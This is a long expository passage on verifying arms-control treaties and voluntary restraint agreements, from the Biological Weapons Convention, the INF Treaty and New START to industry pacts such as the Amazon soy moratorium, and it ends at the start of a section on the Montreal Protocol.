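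The United States gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for any rival to do the same, because his advisers thought them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its own programme. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that used work on vaccines and drugs as cover for weapons work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

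Many of the people running the Soviet biological weapons programme believed the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of secret work.

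American officials suspected Soviet cheating but badly underestimated it. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which some American scientists found plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

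Inspections might have corrected both errors, but proof of American compliance might not have ended the Soviet programme. Its supporters included senior officers and the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who had persuaded the leadership that genetics would make new weapons possible. They had reasons for cheating that did not depend on what the United States was doing.

### How the INF Treaty counted missiles

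The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It combined several ways of checking compliance.

| Check | What it involved |
|---|---|
| Data exchange | Each side listed its missiles, launchers and sites, and updated the list every six months |
| Baseline inspections | Inspectors counted what was at the listed sites in July and August 1988 |
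| Elimination inspections | Inspectors watched the other side burn, blow up, crush or launch its missiles |
| Short-notice inspections | Up to 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for five |
| Factory monitoring | Up to 30 inspectors lived beside one missile plant in each country for up to 13 years |

The data exchange gave inspectors a missile count to check. Once they had confirmed it and watched that many missiles destroyed, a country could cheat only by hiding missiles or building new ones. Short-notice inspections made it risky to hide missiles at listed sites. An inspection team gave at least 16 hours' notice before arriving in the country, named the site only after landing, and had to reach it within nine hours.

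The factory monitors watched for new missiles. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked very similar. American inspectors at the gate measured vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile, and from 1990 they could X-ray the missile canisters. Soviet inspectors did similar work outside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, and neither team had free access to the plant it monitored.

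By the deadline of June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The treaty let them keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems, and it gave inspectors no right to search unlisted sites. The United States had proposed inspections almost anywhere, but backed away in 1987 when the Soviet Union proved willing to accept them. American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors visiting their sites. The gap in inspection became apparent in 1990, when it emerged that the Soviet Union had supplied SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty was signed.

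The inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, and the treaty continued without them. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for some missiles, and then at shorter range from a mobile one. He said the two sets of tests together had given Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia replied that the missile could not reach 500 kilometres, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed a 9M729 canister, but nobody could determine the missile's range by looking at it.

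The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019. Putin then promised not to deploy the missiles it had banned in any region where the United States had not deployed its own. NATO dismissed the offer because, by its account, Russia had already deployed one of them, the 9M729. Russia dropped the promise on 4 August 2025, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

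The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has permanent inspectors, but its record is also mixed. The inspectors have been very good at confirming the destruction of declared weapons and much worse at finding undeclared ones. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, the last of them in the United States in July 2023. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013 and handed over a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Russia declared its own stockpile destroyed in September 2017, and six months later, according to Britain, Russian operatives used the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury. Any party may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

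### Why inspection is hard to accept

Two rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce and save the cost of the weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the obstacle is monitoring. Monitoring shows whether a state is secretly arming, but it can also help a rival attack by showing where the state's forces are, how it protects them and where it is weak. On their account, an agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough about arming without revealing too much that would help an attacker.

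It isn't always possible to meet both limits. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 2 required a 50% chance of discovery, and joint restraint was worth 2 more to each side than joint adoption. If inspections that give a 50% chance of discovery expose enough to harm the inspected side by more than 2, that side does better to refuse them and race. A harsher penalty, if someone can impose it, reduces the access inspectors need. A penalty of 4 would lower the required chance to 25%, which less intrusive inspections might provide.

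Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed it. The inspectors searched the organisations that protected him, and the United States used the inspections to gather intelligence. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those organisations.

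During the Cold War, satellites eased the trade-off between verifying arms treaties and protecting military secrets. Soviet leaders had rejected inspections for decades as licensed spying. By 1972 each superpower could count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, and verifying a treaty this way revealed little that the satellites weren't already collecting. The first agreements on long-range missiles therefore limited launchers, which satellites could see, but not the number of warheads on each missile.

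In the article's model, only one side can arm. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results still hold when both sides can, which matters because in most arms races either side could cheat.

### Technologies with civilian uses

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to technologies with both military and civilian uses. They distinguish two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. If the two look alike, inspectors need to see more before they can rule out cheating. The second is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. The wider its use, the more unrelated secrets inspectors come across.

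Long-range rockets have few uses apart from launching warheads and satellites, so inspectors who examine them learn little about the rest of an economy. Ships are widely used, so inspectors who enter a yard to check a limit on battleships may also see submarines, repairs and commercial designs. An agreement is hardest to reach when inspectors need a great deal of access and that access exposes the host's unrelated activities.

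Biological weapons bans are hard to verify because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and pharmaceutical companies own thousands of them. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets. The INF Treaty was easier to verify because it covered missiles that had no civilian use and came from a few known factories. Advanced AI chips look more like fermenters than missiles, since both armies and ordinary businesses use them.

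### How far the trade-off explains the record

Pauly (2025) offers another explanation for Iraq's behavior. *The art of coercion* argues that Iraq did not disclose fully mainly because it believed sanctions would never end, whatever it did. American officials gave it reason to believe this. In 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that compliance on weapons alone would not be enough to end sanctions. A state that expects punishment either way has no reason to admit inspectors, even if they would expose nothing of military value. The two explanations can both be true, but Pauly's requires a different remedy, which is a credible promise to reward compliance.

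Some agreements fail because the parties want different things. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states seek arms limits for disarmament, for stability or for advantage, and that the successful treaties served several of these aims at once. Its main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. If so, many rivals would fail to reach a deal even with perfect monitoring. Japan's departure from the naval treaties fits this account better than Coe and Vaynman's, because Japan objected to its ratio, not to inspectors.

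Negotiators can also design inspections to ease the trade-off between openness and secrecy. The monitors at Votkinsk learned what left the factory without learning how the missiles worked. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, agreements must balance openness and secrecy, but states have reached them in tense periods as well as calm ones.

Recent events have nevertheless made the fear of exposure more credible. *Is the U.S. about to 'cheat' on the Iran nuclear deal?* (Vaynman, 2017) used access to Iran's military sites as an example of the trade-off. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that international inspectors had visited for years, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. The attackers had other sources on those sites, so inspections may have added little to what they knew, but a government deciding whether to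 admit inspectors will remember that inspected sites were later bombed.

### New START loses its inspectors

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data twice a year, notified each other of changes, and could each carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and the hosts exposed its front end with the warheads covered, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

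Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. Isachenkov (2023), in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, reported that Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. Moscow soon said it would still announce launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States responded to Russia's halt in sharing information by withholding its own data.

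Satellites could still count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile. The State Department's report on 2024 said that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of that year. Inspections would have given American officials much better evidence about such a small margin.

### The offer of September 2025

New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, so it was due to expire on 5 February 2026. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep its central limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to bring back inspections. TASS's *Putin did not pre-notify Trump about New START extension* quotes the Kremlin as saying it had not arranged the offer with Washington beforehand.

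Russia's offer to extend New START by one year was a commitment conditional on American conduct. As Liang (2025) noted in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, Putin did not say that Russia needed an agreement, or even an American announcement, before it would begin. That made the pledge easy to start, but each government had to judge the other's conduct on its own. Putin also said the measure would not work if the United States took steps that upset the balance of deterrence, and he named preparations to put missile interceptors in space, which the Trump administration was planning. This condition was loose enough that Russia could back out even if the United States added no warheads.

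Trump called the proposal a good idea in October but never formally replied. In January 2026 he said of New START, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). On the day it lapsed, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not.

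Russia kept its offer open anyway. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, and that he expected the United States to stay within them for now. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said the United States was not yet talking of a direct increase in warheads but was ready to use its reserve capacity and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. Gatilov was blaming the United States for the treaty's end at the time, so he had no motive to present its conduct favorably.

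So for at least those months neither side openly abandoned the limits, even though one had promised nothing and neither could inspect the other. This is modest evidence that a pledge can work without inspection, but the time needed to deploy warheads may explain as much of the restraint as the pledge does. According to *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), experts think each country would need up to a couple of years to deploy hundreds more warheads, so two countries that had both decided to expand might have looked much the same in July.

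A rival would also gain unusually little from a small breach, such as secretly adding a few dozen warheads, because each country already has enough to destroy the other after being attacked. In the assurance game, this makes the loss from holding back alone small, so each side needs only modest confidence in the other. A larger build-up would matter more. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators in February that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if the limits broke down. That is a reason to accept the offer, because the side that adds warheads more slowly has more to lose from a race.

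### Outsiders on every side

Washington's stated objections were about Russia's record and China. In *The next era of nuclear arms control*, an essay published after the treaty expired, Secretary of State Rubio (2026) presented its end as a move towards agreements with more than two parties. According to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, he argued that Russia had made New START unworkable in 2023, and that China's arsenal had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and was projected to exceed 1,000 by 2030. A bipartisan commission had already advised in 2023 that the United States prepare to reload some or all of its reserve warheads, since it might have to fight both countries at once. If American planners share that concern, a limit matched only by Russia is worth less to them than it was in 2010.

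China and Russia now set conditions that depend on other governments acting. China refuses to join talks on reductions while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and has told them to cut first. It also urged the United States to accept Putin's offer. Lavrov said on 5 December 2026, according to Kommersant, that returning to the lapsed agreements would hardly be useful and that Russia could not ignore the arsenals of Britain and France, which are American allies.

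Talks have not begun to resolve this. The Kremlin's spokesman said in September that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). The dialogue that the three presidents announced in Shenzhen in November has no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with their declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). One small sign of movement was that Xi's statement before the meeting, according to the Arms Control Association, left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

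The one-year period Putin proposed ends in February 2027. Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate verified cuts. This would include the outside powers that Washington and Moscow complain about. But China has the least reason to accept, because it would have to stop at about 600 warheads while the United States and Russia kept about 4,000 each.

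## 1953 to 2026: agreements among companies to hold back

Companies that agree to hold back together have an authority above them that can punish a breach, such as a court, a regulator or an insurer, while governments usually do not. But these authorities distrust such agreements, because companies can also agree not to do things the public wants.

### Carmakers and clean exhaust

American carmakers began joint research on exhaust in 1953, while Los Angeles officials were pressing them about smog, and agreed in 1955 to license their pollution-control patents to each other without royalties. According to Time's *Autos*, the federal government had encouraged them to work together. In January 1969, however, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used the joint work to delay pollution controls since 1953.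 In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents from others.

If the charge was true, the patent agreement explains why every company held back. A company that invents a better device normally gains a lead over its rivals, but under the agreement it had to give them the invention for free. The companies would have been in an assurance game, since none could gain by moving first, and so would have needed no penalties.

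Outside suppliers did have a reason to invent. The carmakers told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then met that deadline with their own equipment.

That sequence is suggestive, but no court ruled on the conspiracy. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the companies settled in October 1969 without admitting liability. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* records that the plaintiffs in later private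 suits did not try to prove any specific delay.

In a similar case, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group admitted to European regulators that they had colluded over a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. At regular technical meetings, they discussed the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should go between refills, which limited how thoroughly their cars could clean the exhaust. Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech* dates the collusion to between 2009 and 2014. According to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had colluded to limit its use.

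In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million for a cartel that limited technical development. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021). Competition authorities offer this immunity to make the members of a secret agreement distrust each other. The Commission also cut all the fines by 20 percent because it had never before treated a limit of this kind as a cartel. *The car emission cleaning cartel*, by the law firm Ashurst, explains that competitors in the EU can still cooperate on environmental aims if the cooperation helps competition, but they may not use those aims as cover for a cartel.

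### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into molecules that copy themselves inside bacteria. The scientists asked only for caution in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and did not seek to limit most other research in the field. Berg had already postponed one of his own virus experiments in 1971.

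The signers, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, paused their own work without waiting for anyone else to agree, and invited others to join them. Their letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so the pause had a foreseeable end. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated danger. The riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the participants still ruled out a few experiments, such as those using highly dangerous pathogens. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the research it funded.

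No one is known to have broken the pause. It lasted seven months and covered few experiments, so scientists gave up little by waiting. Few laboratories had the necessary skills and enzymes, and most of them depended on a handful of public funders. A scientist who broke the pause would also have struggled to benefit, since getting credit for a discovery means publishing it.

The incentives changed once laboratories were competing to clone the insulin gene, which had obvious commercial value. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the resulting material. The pause also did not restrain anyone who worked in secret, and in the same years the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, its hidden biological weapons network.

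### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the owners of American nuclear plants faced the possibility that one badly run plant could lead to the closure of all the others. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every company operating a nuclear plant joined. They were promising not to skimp on safety, a narrower restraint than giving up a technology.

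INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff on loan from other operators, who spend about two weeks watching the control room, maintenance and training. They know where a plant might hide its problems. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees found that embarrassment in front of other chief executives was one of INPO's strongest tools.

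Financial pressure adds to the embarrassment of a poor grade. The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when setting premiums. Federal law also makes the operators share liability. If an accident anywhere in the country causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator must contribute, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. On its own, shared liability could encourage carelessness, because others pay part of the bill, but it also gives every operator a reason to want the others inspected.

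INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before federal regulators shut it down in March 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then blamed the senior management of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and other utilities joined in the criticism. In early 1988 the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. The case suggests that INPO's criticism worked best when a government shutdown had already put the company under pressure.

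American reactors became much more reliable over the next two decades, but stricter federal regulation and changes of ownership also contributed, so it is hard to say how much INPO helped. INPO's inspections and the federal regulator both missed corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

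Few industries could easily copy INPO. For most of INPO's early history, its members sold electricity in separate territories and did not compete for customers, so an operator lost little by letting another company's engineers look around its plant.

### Chemical makers without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and required all its members to take part. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. But in its first decade the programme relied mostly on companies' own reports, and the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

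Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic releases between 1987 and 1996 from about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. They estimated each plant's expected releases from its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual releases were above or below that figure. Members polluted more than comparable non-members to start with. Both groups improved, but the members improved more slowly.

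Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in unrecorded ways. In a 2013 study covering 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Weak promises may therefore be worse than no promises, perhaps because membership improves a company's reputation whether or not the company's conduct does.

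In a companion study, however, the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by about 69 percent. The results may differ because an explosion draws public attention, hurts the whole industry and costs the plant's owner a lot of money, while few people notice slightly higher routine releases. The association began requiring outside audits in the 2000s.

### The distillers' broadcasting ban

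American distillers agreed not to advertise spirits on radio in 1936, soon after Prohibition ended, and extended the ban to television in 1948. They feared that Congress would restrict them if they advertised in people's homes. The voluntary code had no penalty, but anyone with a television could detect a breach. The major networks also refused advertisements for spirits.

The distillers' main problem was competition from brewers and winemakers, who had never joined the agreement and advertised on television throughout. Americans' consumption of spirits fell by about a third between 1980 and the mid-1990s. The agreement stopped distillers from taking customers from each other, but it could not stop customers from switching to beer.

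In June 1996 Seagram, one of the largest distillers, advertised Crown Royal whisky on a local television station in Corpus Christi, Texas. President Clinton criticised the move, but the other distillers had no way to punish Seagram, and many shared its complaint about beer. Their association dropped the ban that November. The major networks kept refusing the advertisements for years, so much of the restraint outlasted the agreement.

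### The Amazon soy moratorium

Outsiders were less of a problem for the traders who buy Brazil's soy, because nearly all the large buyers joined their agreement. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign and threats of boycotts, they agreed not to buy or finance soy grown on newly cleared Amazon land. They later set the cutoff for clearing at July 2008. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signatories bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy. A farmer who cleared forest after the cutoff could still sell to smaller traders, but usually at a lower price.

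All the traders relied on a single monitoring system. As Rausch explains in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*, it used satellite images to examine municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of soy, which together held 98 percent of the soy area in the 2018/19 season. Analysts checked every deforested patch larger than 25 hectares for soy and identified farms that had planted it on land cleared after the cutoff. All the traders then knew which farms to avoid, and none had to pay for a separate system or trust another company's word about its suppliers.

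Before the soy moratorium, nearly a third of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest directly. The share then fell almost to zero because farmers planted on land cleared earlier, even though the soy area more than tripled. These figures don't show how much forest the agreement saved, since Brazil was also enforcing its own laws more strictly.

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, used a "triple-differences" design to isolate the moratorium's effect. They took the change in deforestation after 2006 on Amazon land suitable for soy, subtracted the change on unsuitable Amazon land, and then subtracted the same difference outside the Amazon. A police crackdown that slowed all clearing in the Amazon equally would therefore cancel out. They estimated that the moratorium prevented 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first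 decade, give or take 9,000, a reduction of about 35 percent in the areas at risk from soy. They also found that this success depended on public property registries and public monitoring of deforestation.

Dan Nepstad, who led an earlier study in *Science*, credited the agreement with only 5 to 10 percent of the total decline in deforestation, as quoted in Mongabay's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2017). The estimates are closer than they look because most cleared land in the Amazon becomes cattle pasture, so a large effect where soy can grow is a much smaller share of the total.

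Farmers' groups resented the Soy Moratorium because it was stricter than the law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20 percent of a property. Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, passed a law withdrawing tax breaks from companies whose environmental standards exceeded legal requirements. In April 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the state to withdraw them (Reuters, *Brazil's Supreme Court deals blow to Amazon 'Soy Moratorium'*, 2025). The head of the state's soy producers' association put the tax breaks at about 4 billion reais ($744 million) a year (Associated Press, *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur*).

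At the same time, competition law threatened the monitoring. On 18 August 2025 CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a cartel case against two trade associations and 30 trading companies. It ordered them to stop collecting and sharing commercial information about soy, to stop their audits, and to take documents about the moratorium off their websites. Without the shared information and audits, no trader could have checked whether the others were complying. On 30 September CADE's council upheld the order but suspended it until the end of the year. The commissioner in charge of the case had wanted the order to apply at once, arguing that companies can weaken competition by sharing suppliers' names and sales volumes even if they never discuss prices.

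The tax change took effect on 1 January 2026, and that month ABIOVE, the association of the main traders, announced it was leaving the moratorium. It said individual companies could stay if they gave up the tax breaks, but by July none remained on the list of signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). A trader that stayed alone would have lost the tax breaks while its competitors kept theirs and bought the soy it refused. A Supreme Court judge had meanwhile suspended the cartel case and other proceedings over the moratorium, so taxes probably did more than competition law to end the agreement.

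On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that both the Soy Moratorium and the state tax laws were constitutional, as Sa Pessoa reported in *Contradictions found in Brazil's goal to slow soy production, Amazon deforestation*. The court also ordered an end to proceedings that challenged the agreement's legality, and CADE closed its case, according to MLex's *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). Traders may therefore make such an agreement, but states may penalize them for it through taxes. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense.

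The cartel accusation looks weak. Rausch and colleagues compared the prices paid to farmers in markets under the moratorium with prices in nearby markets outside it, and found no systematic difference. Their article has co-authors from WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which supported the moratorium in court, but the finding is more consistent with an agreement about where soy is grown than with one about its price.

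They also project that the end of the soy moratorium will cause 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. The Brazilian soy producers' association disputes this, pointing out in Bouças's *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation* (2026) that deforestation alerts fell by 37.5 percent between August 2025 and May 2026. The traders left only in January 2026, so those figures can't show whether the ten-year forecast is right.

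Foreign governments may still make it costly to leave the agreement. In June 2026, the US trade representative cited the Mato Grosso law as an unfair trade advantage in a decision supporting a 25 percent tariff on Brazil.

### DuPont's promise about CFCs

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, told Congress that year that it would stop making them if credible scientific data showed that they could not be used without a threat to health. It repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975. This if-then commitment depended on evidence and not on what competitors did, and DuPont itself would judge whether the condition had been met.

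For more than a decade, DuPont said the evidence was insufficient. It opposed early regulation and shelved most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new limits looked unlikely. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and measurements in 1987 linked it to chlorine from CFCs. Three US senators then asked DuPont to keep its promise. On 4 March 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not yet justify dramatic cuts.

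On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes. DuPont had rejected the case for large cuts at the start of the month, but on 24 March it announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely, so the new evidence influenced its decision.

But DuPont also had less to lose by then. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol the previous September, which would limit its competitors' production too, and DuPont had resumed work on substitutes, which it could hope to sell for more. DuPont's promise did not mention competitors, but the company acted on it only after governments had begun to restrain them. DuPont would have had less room to wait if the promise had stated how much ozone loss was enough and let an outsider judge whether it had occurred.

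### Why some agreements lasted

As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, much depended on the chance of discovery, the penalty and the gain from breaking the promise.

| Agreement | Chance of discovery | Penalty | Gain from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA pause | High for anyone who published | Lost funding and reputation | Small over seven months |
| INPO | High, through inspections | Dearer insurance, lost reputation, pressure from regulators | Modest, since members rarely competed |
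| Responsible Care | Low for routine pollution | Almost none at first | Lower costs |
| Distillers' ban | Certain | Almost none | Rose as beer took customers |
| Soy moratorium | High, through satellites | Lost customers abroad | Rose sharply when states withdrew tax breaks |

Being able to observe a breach helps only if somebody is willing and able to respond. Companies could not have hidden whisky advertisements, and traders left the soy moratorium openly. In both cases leaving had become more valuable, and the remaining members could do little about it.

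These agreements usually had backing from outsiders. Public funders supported the DNA pause, insurers and a federal regulator supported INPO, and foreign buyers supported the soy moratorium. Responsible Care had no comparable backing in its early years, which may be why its members could neglect routine pollution. The soy moratorium also shows the risk of relying on outsiders, because a state government could offer traders more to leave than their customers offered them to stay.

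This list may make such agreements look more durable than they are, because it includes only well-documented cases, and agreements that collapsed in their first months probably left fewer records. Lasting longer also does not prove that an agreement was better. The DNA pause ended after seven months because its participants had agreed on something better, while the carmakers' patent agreement lasted from 1955 until the government sued.

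## 1987 to 2025: pledges that take effect only when enough others sign

DuPont gave up CFCs only after governments had agreed to restrain its competitors too. The governments' agreement, the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, bound none of them until enough had ratified it. A threshold like this protects each country from holding back while too few others do. But whoever sets the threshold also decides who can block the agreement and who can stay outside and profit from it.

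### Two treaty thresholds

*Article 16* of the Montreal Protocol, as published by the UN Environment Programme, required at least eleven ratifications before the treaty could take effect, from parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of CFCs and related chemicals. The share of consumption mattered more than the number of ratifications, since eleven small countries could have ratified without helping the ozone layer much. No single country could block the treaty, because even the United States, the largest consumer, used less than a third. The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the article allowed.

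The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 instead takes effect only when all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, according to *History of the Treaty*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). These states had nuclear power or research reactors when the treaty was negotiated, and nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

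Each of the 44 therefore has a veto, and some of the nine are waiting for others to move first. Pakistan has linked its signature to India's, and many diplomats expect China to ratify only after the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. India objected to the entry clause from the start, as an attempt to pressure it into joining, and blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva, but the UN General Assembly adopted the text anyway.

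The negotiators were so strict because Britain, Russia and China wanted the treaty to bind India, and because a ban without India, Pakistan and Israel would have left out some of the states most likely to test. In Schelling's terms, they thought the smallest group worth forming was very large. That now looks too cautious, since the big powers have kept their moratoria despite tests by outsiders. A lower threshold would at least have given the ratifying states the right to inspect each other, though not the holdouts they suspect most.

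A percentage threshold can also give one country a veto. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after 55 ratifications, which had to include industrial countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States, which accounted for 36 percent, pulled out in 2001. The others then could not reach 55 percent without Russia, which accounted for 17 percent. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

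### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

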